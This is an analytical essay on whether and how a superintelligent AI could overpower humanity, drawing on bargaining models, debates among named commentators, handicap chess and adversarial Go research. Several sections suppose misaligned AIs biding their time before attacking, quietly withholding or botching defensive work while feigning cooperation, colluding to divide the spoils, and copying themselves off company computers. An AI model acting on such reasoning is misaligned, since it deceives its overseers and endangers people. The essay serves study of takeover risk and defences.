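Political scientists use a similar comparison to explain why most disputes between countries don't end in war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies James Fearon's 1995 model of war to AIs with roughly human-level power. War destroys things, so both sides can usually do better by dividing what they are fighting over. Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of winning, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 10 percent of the total. The AI can then expect 70 percent from fighting and people can expect 10 percent, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave the AI between 70 and 90 percent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post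 about rivalry between countries, likewise expects a negotiated split to roughly reflect military strength.

Fearon argues that countries fight mainly because they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein thinks both problems would be especially bad between people and AIs, since the AIs' abilities would be hard to measure and would keep growing. Brennan-Marquez is more hopeful and expects a powerful AI to cooperate with people, avoid them or pay them, because powerful groups often settle into such arrangements. But these arguments depend on both sides being powerful. Goldstein excludes AIs dramatically stronger than people, which he compares to humans stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap widens.

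The threshold also falls if the AI can survive a failed attack. If failure leaves it with a share *r*, it attacks when:

*p* > (*s* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

An AI that already has 90 percent of what it wants would need a 0.9 chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile if failure would leave it with nothing, 0.8 if it would keep half, and 0.5 if it would keep 80 percent. Kokotajlo thought the AI would have the advantage even in a messy war. If he is right, a few communities that survived behind their filters would prevent extinction without giving the AI much reason to hold back. To deter it, survivors or some other power would have to be able to take something from it.

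People could also try to make peace more attractive to an AI. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considers building AIs that can be satisfied with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what they would gain by cooperating and by attacking successfully. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson pointed out that a small share might be enough if each further gain mattered less to the AI than the last. For example, if an AI valued a share by its square root, a quarter of the world's resources would be worth half as much to it as all of them, and it would need better than even odds before it attacked. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought any such deal would be fake, because people couldn't enforce it or check whether the AI meant to keep it. This is a strong objection to trusting an AI's promise but a weaker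 one to deterrence, because an AI that expects to be worse off if it attacks has a reason not to, regardless of what it has promised.

That reason may not last. Suppose the AI has 0.7 of what it wants and a 0.6 chance of winning if it attacks today, but expects a 0.95 chance in five years. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that people discover its goals and take everything from it, waiting and then attacking gives it about a 0.86 chance (0.98⁵ × 0.95). That is better than either attacking now or keeping 0.7 forever, so the AI stays peaceful for five years and then attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons that, however slowly they grow, will "all look at each other and nod and then roast you" once they are mature.

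Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote that line and reject it. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They expect a long intermediate period in which AIs are hard to control but unable to conquer anyone, much as Microsoft is now, and they think people would use that time to find and correct problems. On this view, a delay is valuable even if the AI means to attack when it ends.

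However, better detection might lead the AI to attack at once. If the yearly risk of discovery were 10 percent, waiting would give it only about a 0.56 chance of success, and it couldn't count on keeping its share by staying peaceful either. People who expected the AI to grow stronger would also have a reason to strike first.

### An argument that names no method

Barnett and his co-authors' main complaint is that a theory that predicts only what superintelligent AIs will do, and nothing about earlier AIs, is "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning to theology. They were writing mostly about the goals an AI would have, but the complaint applies at least as well to its methods. However many plans fail, a better one might exist, and if one does, nobody may be left to confirm it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky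 and Soares's book, similarly asks for extraordinary evidence and says the book offers thought experiments instead.

One could reply that the opposite claim, that no unknown method would work, can't be tested before a superintelligence exists either. Until then, both sides may expect to observe the same things. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

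In their essay, Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody could reasonably demand a real hostile superintelligence as proof, but they argue that predictions about one are credible only if they follow from a theory supported by evidence. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence counts, though the essay's standard is slightly less strict than that.

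Some parts of the argument can meet that standard. If more capable AIs are better at finding methods that experts have missed, this should be visible in AIs that fall far short of superintelligence. To test the dispute between Buterin and Demski more directly, researchers could take a defence as it stood on a certain date and count how many of the attacks that people or AIs discovered afterwards it would have stopped. If it would have stopped most of them, that would be evidence that preparing for known attacks also helps against unknown ones, whereas Demski's position would look stronger if it would have stopped few. Neither Buterin nor Demski offered such a count.

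Yudkowsky and Soares would probably doubt that the results carry over to an AI able to kill everyone, because we would have only one chance to get the safeguards right. Barnett and his co-authors see no reason to expect such a sharp difference between that AI and earlier ones. Buterin and Demski disagree in a similar way, since in both disputes one side thinks we can learn about the dangerous cases from the ones we can safely examine.

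### Why neither side can prove its case

Nielsen takes the danger seriously but doubts that his arguments will change anyone's mind. He thinks nobody should expect a conclusive argument for or against extinction by superintelligence, and gives three reasons:

1. The most direct way to prove the danger would be to describe in detail how to kill everyone, and that would help to create it.
2. A strong enough argument would persuade people to prevent the disaster, so the disaster would not happen.
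3. Any method that people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

The first reason makes missing details weaker evidence of safety than they would be for an asteroid. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives an example from nuclear weapons of how much even a hint can reveal. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee published the remark, which helped prompt at least two people to work out plausible designs.

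The second reason is less of an obstacle to proof. Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer before the worst could happen, but scientists could still confirm the chemistry behind the warning. The third reason is too strong. People can often follow a mathematical proof they could never have found, and a superintelligence might likewise find a method that seemed simple once explained.

Nielsen compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks arguments about superintelligence are still at that early stage, and are harder to settle because the AI might do something decisive that nobody can predict. But climate scientists could improve their models by measuring the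 atmosphere, which is a reason to run the tests that are already possible.

### Refuting one scenario

Critics can make the opposite mistake, the one Quirk worried about, of treating flaws in one story as flaws in the whole case for the danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent and thinks the method in the story accounts for 2 of those 30 percentage points. Proof that the method can't work should lower their estimate by at most 2 points, and by less if the AI would have used another method instead.

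Nielsen thinks people make a similar mistake about the risk as a whole. Many find it implausible that an AI would escape human control, so they dismiss every danger from superintelligence, including the danger that people would use its power to do the same harm.

Failed scenarios are still some evidence that no workable method exists. Suppose that if one did exist, people who searched hard would have a 30 percent chance of finding and publishing it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a method exists should lower that to about 41 percent if none is published (0.35 ÷ 0.85). The drop should be smaller if the searchers were more likely to keep a discovery secret. But anyone whose confidence never falls, however many scenarios fail, can fairly be accused of making an untestable claim.

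A refutation also matters more when more stories share the flaw it identifies. An argument that filters would stop a particular disease counts against one plot. Buterin's complaint that only the attacker gets new technology could count against any story that makes the same assumption, even one that never names a method. Demski answered with his separate point that the AIs themselves would make the defences.

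## Who would build and control the defences

Demski's second argument against Buterin is about who would build the defences, and it doesn't depend on unknown methods. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs that later kill everyone also invent nearly everything, so any filter or sensor good enough to spoil the attack would have to come from them. Demski wrote that they could fail to make it, or "produce poor versions", which would leave people without effective defences even if Buterin is right about how well such defences could work.

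Kokotajlo made the same point about the wearable device Buterin imagined. He agreed that people would probably have one if a trustworthy superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones, but he expected OpenBrain to have no independent rivals left by then.

Buterin's first precondition was that Consensus-1 doesn't control everyone's physical security, so he and Demski agree that the defences need an independent builder. They disagree about whether such a builder would exist. Kokotajlo's readers also argued about whether people would notice if their AIs neglected work on the defences.

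### Noticing what is missing

Tom Davidson, who writes about the risk of AI takeover, doubted that an AI could neglect defences "without tipping its hand". If people caught it failing to have an idea it should have had, they could train it to stop, and that training might also remove its hidden goals.

Kokotajlo thought the AI, Consensus-1, would easily get away with leaving out the defence projects that would stop it while making a show of funding many others. He compared this to OpenAI. If its leaders cared a great deal about preventing a concentration of power, he wrote, they would be designing better ways to govern the company and lobbying to make them compulsory for everyone. He said they weren't, but few people took this as proof of bad intentions because there was no consensus that they should.

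Davidson suggested that OpenBrain could test an early AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back.

Suppose the AI left out five defences that would work, and the experts had a 30 percent chance of thinking of each. They would have about an 83 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). But an honest AI's list would also differ from the experts' in many places, so someone would have to tell a suspicious gap from an ordinary difference of opinion. The test also can't reveal a defence that only a superintelligence would think of, or one that the AI agrees to build and then builds badly.

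Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, asked how much pressure the AI would be under. He thought demands for reform from the American government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect on OpenAI, while demands from a few nonprofits would have little. A whole company demanding defences from its own AIs seemed to him more like the first case. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been picturing a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about terrorists and China, while a few employees below them were suspicious of it.

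Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to make the effort his test required. So they mostly agree that determined people could make neglect much harder to hide, but that OpenBrain's leaders probably wouldn't try hard enough. That fits the story, in which the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 after safety staff report warning signs.

### How much a lead is worth

A rival company wouldn't have to catch OpenBrain's AI cheating, because it could build the defences itself. Whether they would be ready in time depends partly on how far the most capable AI is ahead of its nearest rival. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lead would be too much. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even during an intelligence explosion, when AIs take over AI research and progress becomes much faster.

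At least one of those companies would also need an AI that people could trust. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely, because he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a careful company by more than three months. If he was right, the safest AI would tend not to be the strongest.

Recent leads in AI capability have been short. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports figures from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until February 2024. By the end of June 2026 the top position had changed hands 17 times, and the median model had held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead in that period, at just over three months.

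These figures suggest that Kokotajlo's three-month condition is realistic at today's pace, though they count models, so a company that overtakes its own earlier model also adds to the total. Other groups are further behind:

- The best open models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.
- In cyber abilities, which matter more for this dispute, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them six to seven months behind.
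- Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI found that the gap varied between four months and 14.

The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. All these comparisons also depend on models that outsiders can test, while a company may use a stronger one internally for months. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is otherwise critical of the AI Futures Project's newer plan, but praises it for recommending a limit on the gap between internal and released models.

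A lead of a given length would also matter more during an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, and the seven-week median would equal about 16 months. In the paper's example of a twentieth century compressed this way, only about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. A country six months behind might understand only the physics when its enemy was about to have the bomb.

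But not everything would move ten times as fast, and Davidson based his reply on this. He thought a six-month delay was tolerable because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Suppose it needs three years to build its robots, and a rival that starts six months later needs two years to install filters and sensors. The rival finishes with six months to spare. If the AI could attack after one year, the rival would be only a quarter of the way through. A short lead helps less when a takeover has to be slow, so anyone persuaded by Lee's doubts about how fast an AI could act should also worry less about leads.

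A sudden discovery would be harder to cope with. Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, opens with a scenario described as the worst case, in which one developer finds "some magic leap", such as nanotechnology or a hundredfold increase in computing, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else does. Its competitors would then be left far behind. The lead changed seventeen times in a little over two years, which is evidence that no such leap has happened lately but doesn't rule one out.

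### Humans with the second-best AI

Lee thinks people should compare the AI's strength with that of humans who have their own AI advisers. In his review for Understanding AI, he pointed out that you can easily avoid humiliation by a chess program if you run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends, and that you would then win about half the time. People facing a rogue AI could likewise ask other AIs what to do. He wrote that the important question is whether the best AI would become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

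He expects it wouldn't. He thinks the first superhuman AI will probably be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and that rival companies will release something similar within a few months. Even if they didn't, people could copy the leading model and give the copies other goals through further training or different instructions, so one rogue copy would face many loyal ones.

Lee admitted that if an AI could master the design of living things in a week, he might find it plausible that it would get far enough ahead to outsmart everyone. His confidence about advisers therefore depends heavily on his belief that experiments slow discovery.

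The chess example also assumes that the program is trying to help its user win. An adviser that wanted the user to lose could give excellent advice until the decisive moment, and a player who couldn't have found the good moves might not recognise the bad one. Lee agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that engineers can't design AIs to follow instructions predictably, so it is odd for him to rely on retrained copies for protection. He could answer that a somewhat unreliable adviser is still useful, especially if people consult several and compare their answers, but comparing answers works only if the advisers don't all fail in the same way.

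Kokotajlo raised this problem about DeepCent's AI, the second-best in his scenario. It might be strong enough to expose OpenBrain's AI, but it is misaligned too, because DeepCent raced just as hard. American leaders wouldn't trust an adviser from a Chinese company anyway, and he thought they would be right not to.

### Flaws that rivals might share

Demski doubted that more companies would solve this. He wrote that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies, instead of three to five, would all train their AIs by similar methods on similar data. He added that AIs had already started to act like other AIs because one model's output had ended up in another's training data.

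Later that month, *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, showed that one model can pass traits to another through data that never mentions them. The researchers gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

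However, the effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, as models from different companies normally do. The study therefore only weakly supports Demski's claim about thousands of companies. It is a bigger concern for Lee's plan to fight a rogue AI with copies of itself, since the copies would share the rogue AI's starting point and could pick up its tendencies from data it had produced.

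Different companies' AIs could still end up with the same flaws without any hidden signals, because the companies reward them for similar things. But one of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that in July 2025 Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had major behaviour problems that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model didn't share. The reader blamed Musk's attempt to give Grok right-wing views. This is only slight evidence that rival AIs would have different goals, because flaws that show up in public are probably a poor guide to hidden goals.

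### Would misaligned AIs side with each other?

Even AIs that want different things might cooperate against people. Finnveden hoped that governments would buy military AI from several companies, so that different units would run on different systems. But he thought these AIs might all be misaligned despite their separate histories, and might "collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils".

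Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arm itself in a way that would survive betrayal by all of OpenBrain's AIs, but he didn't expect it to. Doing so would slow the country in its race with China, its leaders would already have decided that the AIs were safe, and the AIs would be extremely good at lobbying against it.

Davidson asked why the AIs would side with each other "rather than with some human group". A single AI could report all the others, and people could offer it a reward for doing so. Another reader, GideonF, gave the example of three misaligned AIs. If humanity offered one of them 80 percent of the universe's reachable resources for helping to defeat the other two, it might prefer that to the third it would get from a joint victory.

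A small model shows when an offer like this would work. Suppose *n* AIs plan to divide everything equally, and their plan has a 90 percent chance of success if none of them changes sides. Each can then expect 0.9/*n*. An AI that changes sides receives a share *d* from people, but only if people win and keep their word, which happens with probability *t*. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should change sides when:

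*d* × *t* > 0.9 / *n*

The table gives the share that people would have to exceed.

| Number of AIs | If *t* is 0.9 | If *t* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 percent | no offer is enough |
| 10 | 10 percent | 36 percent |

With more AIs, each has less to gain from the plot, so people can win one over by offering it less. A world with many developers could therefore be safer even if every AI in it were misaligned, a possibility Demski overlooks in the comment. But this holds only if the AIs have different goals. If they all had the same goal, each would count a victory by any of them as its own, and to win one over people would have to offer at least as much as all the AIs together stood to gain.

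Davidson and Finnveden argued mostly about *t*. Davidson thought people might be better at making deals than even a superintelligence, because people have courts and laws that they are committed to upholding. AIs planning a coup would be lying and breaking the law, so each would have less reason to trust the others. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win.

Finnveden expected the AIs to make sure that each kept some power to harm the others after the takeover, so that none had to rely on promises. Davidson conceded that AIs would probably be more willing than people to do this. A few people acting alone would also find it hard to give an AI rights that nobody could later take away. Finnveden thought it less than 50 percent likely that humanity would make generous offers, even if they would prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that only a few people would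 need to agree to the small payment he thought might satisfy some AIs.

They also disagreed about whether people could judge one very capable AI's claim that another was plotting. If the accused AI denied it, the evidence might be too complicated for anyone to follow. Davidson thought some evidence would be simple, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself off the company's computers. A careful AI would avoid leaving such evidence and choose a plan that was hard to explain, but this would limit its options.

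There is little direct evidence about whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate with each other. METR reported that hundreds of agents joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but all of them were OpenAI's.

### Whether anyone builds them in time

Yudkowsky had pointed to chatbot delusions and Covid as signs that people don't build defences before they need them, even when they could.

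Computer security went somewhat better in 2026, when at least one company gave defenders a dangerous new ability before giving it to everyone. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself. Organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix flaws before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

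This is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, but a limited one. Disclosing a flaw doesn't repair every computer that has it. Software is also unusually easy to update because fixes can be downloaded, while physical defences such as air filters have to be made and installed.

It also shows both sides of Demski's argument. One of the leading AI companies provided the defence and decided who would get it first. If the company's AI had been misaligned, it could have reported most of the flaws it found and withheld a few. Checking the reported flaws, which people can do without trusting the AI, wouldn't reveal the ones it left out. The best safeguard would be a search of the same code by a rival's AI, but an open model six or seven months behind might miss the flaws that matter.

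### The scenario nobody has quite written

Kokotajlo conceded that a real war would probably be messier than the story, but he still expected humanity to lose if the first superintelligence was deceptive and both its maker and the American government trusted it. At that point, he wrote, the AIs "are the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards".

He therefore asked Buterin for an alternative scenario of three to five pages. It would start with a page on the defensive technology that people could begin building now, and another on when events diverge from *AI 2027*. The rest would explain either how OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs fail to take over by about 2035 even though political and corporate leaders trust them, or why the leaders never came to trust them.

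Kokotajlo predicted that writing the proposal out in detail would expose problems. For example, Buterin would have to say who would build the tools to help people resist the AI's persuasion. Kokotajlo thought nobody would be able to build them before 2028, and by then Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried. He said he hoped he was wrong, and he later gave Davidson the same challenge. The podcast *Scaling Laws*, published by Lawfare, calls this kind of test "scenario scrutiny". It is a good way to find missing steps, but a complete scenario can still be very unlikely.

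Buterin doesn't seem to have published such a scenario, but the LessWrong user shanzson published a version he called "Vitalik-inspired" in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*. In it, a household robot kills a person in early 2028, and the government makes OpenBrain pause. A struggling competitor later releases an engineered virus to damage OpenBrain's reputation. The resulting pandemic helps push the United States and China into an agreement to stop AI research and reduce computing power.

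One person replied that the story was somewhat plausible until early 2028 and implausible after that. They argued that a misaligned AI wouldn't murder people at home, because that would get it shut down, and would instead do its job well until it expected to win. shanzson answered that even a superintelligence might make mistakes, and that hackers could tamper with a robot. He has a point about accidents, but his scenario doesn't really answer the challenge. In it, humanity survives mainly because visible disasters frighten governments into a treaty, and the defences play only a small part.

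The nonprofit Foresight Institute has published a more detailed picture, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, of a world built on Buterin's principles. They consulted Buterin, among others, though the institute warns that contributors don't necessarily endorse the result. The scenario includes communities with local food supplies and power systems that can disconnect from the grid in an emergency. The institute presents it as an alternative to the usual stories about rapid progress and central control, so it doesn't start from Kokotajlo's problem of how to stop powerful AIs that have already won their leaders' trust.

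*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, comes closest to describing a world with many independent builders. Presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, it sets out an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that it would be terrible for a monopoly or a small group of companies to control AI. *AI 2040* would ban intelligence explosions and make companies publish their research, so that others in several countries can catch up. It would also have independently trained AIs monitor one another, to make sabotage and collusion harder.

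Only a small part of the new wealth in this scenario pays for defensive technology, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Mowshowitz quotes Soares, who called the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen but doubted that it would work as written. Soares thinks people who rely on AIs for help with alignment will probably settle on wrong answers, a danger that having more companies wouldn't remove.

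The plan would stop anyone from getting far ahead, which would give Buterin the several comparable AIs he wanted. The plan puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at 5 to 20 percent. If they did, Kokotajlo would still expect about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

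## How great an advantage in ability each argument needs

*AI 2040* would keep the most capable AI only slightly ahead of its rivals. The larger the advantage an AI needs to defeat everyone else, the better this precaution works. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that it is easy to predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a person. But Stockfish has an enormous advantage in ability, and it starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent. Chess players can calculate how much a smaller advantage is worth, and they have also tried games in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces.

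### What a rating difference predicts

Chess organisations express a player's strength as an Elo rating. A strong grandmaster has a rating of about 2600, and an international master, one title lower, has about 2400. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player can expect to score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half.

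| Rating difference (*d*) | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

In the Elo rating system, every 400 points of advantage multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, from even to 10 to 1 and then to 100 to 1. The first 400 points raise the expected score by 0.41, and the next 400 raise it by only 0.08. If the real world worked like this, an AI with an 800-point advantage would almost certainly win an otherwise even contest. An AI with a 100-point advantage would be the favourite, but nobody could be confident that it would win a single contest. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore be justified in being nearly certain that the AI would win only if the gap were very large, or if small advantages added up over many rounds.

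Lee objected to chess as a model partly because the players start with equal forces, which lets even a small difference in intelligence decide the game. He also objected in Understanding AI that chess players can see the whole board, while generals know little about what the enemy is doing, and that the rules of chess are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. One of his readers added that a chess game has a definite end and that it is fairly easy to tell who is winning during play.

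Hidden information doesn't protect people by itself, since programs have beaten professionals at poker, where players can't see each other's cards. A more serious difference is that chess has simpler rules than the real world, and no experiment with chess can remove it. But we can easily test the objection that both sides in chess start with equal forces by taking some of the stronger player's pieces off the board.

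### Chess without a queen

Volunteers who work on Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have built versions that start with a piece missing. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs them on his home computers, and anyone can play them on the website Lichess. The results in the table come from Kaufman (2025), *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*; Marcogio9 (2024), *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*; and Leela Chess Zero (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

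| Leela's missing piece | Opponents | Time for each person | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Players in the world's top 50 | Blitz (a few minutes) | 96 percent of 80 games |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 87.5 percent of 16 games |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, a grandmaster | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83 percent of 18 games |
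| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75 percent of 59 games |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71 percent of 31 games |

Leela beat most masters while missing a knight or rook, a handicap that would normally decide a game between masters. Lee's objection is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least in chess, because enough ability can make up for a large material disadvantage.

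Extra time helps people considerably. Leela without a rook scored 75 percent in blitz against grandmasters averaging 2714, which by the Elo formula means it played at about 2909. In the long games in Jerusalem it played at only 2321. The Leela Chess Zero project puts the difference at about 600 points, compared with about 500 between blitz and long games in ordinary chess, and suggests that extra time helps people more when the program has a handicap. But Leela played at 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem, which makes the difference about 490. The evidence that a handicap increases the benefit of extra time is therefore thin, but the ordinary benefit is large enough to turn a person's probable loss into a probable win.

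Even one extra second per move can help the weaker player. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive games against a version of Leela that gives up its queen for the opponent's knight. When people had about three minutes each, Leela scored more than 86 percent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then gave people an extra second per move, and Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points, though people had also had more practice by then. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added over a minute to their time. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, eventually won the prize by 20 points to 14, and nobody else managed an even score.

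Leela wins these games partly by playing moves that would be bad against a perfect opponent. Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess programs, explains that finding the best move matters much less here than keeping the position tense. Leela often has to worsen its position further, for example by giving up pawns, to create chances to win. Its developers trained it against a program that imitates strong human players. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, was also far better than any human at ordinary chess, but it scored only a third of the points in 21 games against grandmasters with the same knight handicap and the same 15 minutes. Leela's success therefore came from learning how people go wrong as well as from being good at chess.

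People must make very few mistakes to beat the chess engine Leela, even when it starts without a rook. In Jerusalem, nobody won with moves that a computer rated less than 97 percent accurate, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. The LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares the experience to playing while tired, because each loss seems to come from an avoidable blunder.

### Where the comparison runs out

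These handicaps are smaller than the one Lee had in mind. By the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), a side's starting pieces, excluding the king, are worth 39 points. Without its queen, Leela still has 77 percent of that. The largest handicap in the LessWrong data removes the queen and both rooks, which leaves 51 percent. An AI that had just escaped from a company's computers would control a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and we can't learn from these games whether ability would make up for that.

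Leela's results also get worse as its options shrink. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, played Leela without its knights and bishops and won after about ten attempts, in a game that lasted about 40 minutes. They thought they won because Leela's few remaining pieces had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger. The winners in Jerusalem similarly found ways to simplify the game into an endgame they could win.

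This supports the claim that superior intelligence is most useful in a rich domain, where nobody can search through all the options. It also suggests that people could defend against a smarter opponent without predicting its plan if they limit what it can do, for example by restricting the machines it can control. They would have to do this early, while they still have more resources than it does.

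The effect of time is harder to apply to the real world. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people could put them under time pressure like that of blitz chess. But if it had to wait for experiments or for someone to build its factories, people would get more time as well. In the games, Leela moved within a second or two even when its opponents had 90 minutes, so slower play helped only the people, whereas an AI waiting for a factory could use the delay to think.

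### How much smarter, and how much that is worth

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Gavin Runeblade suggested that arguments about how a superintelligence would attack humanity are really arguments about how much smarter than humans it would be. Handicap chess shows why this is only partly right. Suppose a shortage of resources costs the stronger side *h* rating points. Its expected score becomes:

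expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*d* − *h*)/400))

| Advantage in ability (*d*) | Cost of the handicap (*h*) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 1,200 | 0.09 |
| 1,600 | 1,200 | 0.91 |

These figures are only illustrative, because there is no Elo scale for taking over the world. But they show that two people who agree about how smart the AI is can still make opposite predictions if they disagree about how much resources and defences are worth.

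Lee expects a small *d* and a large *h*, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about both. Runeblade's comment fits that dispute fairly well, since a large enough *d* would overcome almost any *h*.

It fits the exchange between Buterin and Kokotajlo less well. Buterin accepted the scenario's *d* and argued that defences could make *h* much larger. Kokotajlo thought the AIs would also be in the stronger position, which makes *h* negative. They could agree about the AI's intelligence and still disagree about *h*.

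### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

The formula also assumes that a single number describes how good a player is. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception. The researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human, though training it took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

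The attacking program loses to most amateurs at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Human experts can learn the trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions for every move, the attacker still won 72 percent of the games.

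Professionals lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses 97 percent of its games against the attacker, but the attacker loses to amateurs. From the 97 percent score alone, the Elo formula would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, which would make it far stronger than any human. These results show that an AI that is better than people overall can have a weakness that no competent person has.

It would be risky to rely on finding such a weakness in a superintelligence. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't learn from its defeats. A company can test its own AI in much the same way before releasing it, but nobody could practise against a real takeover and then start again.

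An AI could also practise its attacks on people in advance, as the researchers did against a copy of KataGo. It could test attacks on copies of the software people rely on, or train against models of human behaviour, as Leela did. Laws and institutions change slowly, so for a fast AI they would be almost as fixed as that copy of KataGo.

### Attempts to repair the programs

The Go results also provide a small version of the test needed in Buterin and Demski's dispute, which is to build a defence against a known attack and see how it does against later ones. Wang and colleagues first found a different trick, which made KataGo end the game too early. They blocked it completely by adding a strict rule about when KataGo could pass. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found the trick with the ring.

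Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three ways to repair that weakness.

| Repair | Result against earlier attacks | Result against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Train KataGo on positions from the attack | Never lost to the original attacker | A retrained attacker won 92 percent of games, using 8 percent as much computing as the defence |
| Train an attacker and a defender in turn, for nine rounds | Lost only a few percent of games | One attacker won 90 percent, using 26 percent as much computing; another won 81 percent, using less than 5 percent |
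| Replace KataGo's type of neural network | Not applicable, because the researchers trained a new program | The new program also lost to attacks with rings |

The researchers expected a reliable defence to be easy to build in Go. The attacker can only make legal moves, the programs play far better than people, and a novice can learn to avoid the trap. The peer-reviewed version of the paper by Tseng and colleagues still concludes that no defence withstood an attacker that could adapt to it.

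This is evidence for Demski's view that blocking known attacks offers little reassurance. But the defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same research, reports that a new attack beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 65 percent of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions a move, and in 27 percent when it examined about 65,000. Most of the reliable new attacks used some kind of ring, so the defenders knew roughly what to look for but still hadn't fixed the weakness.

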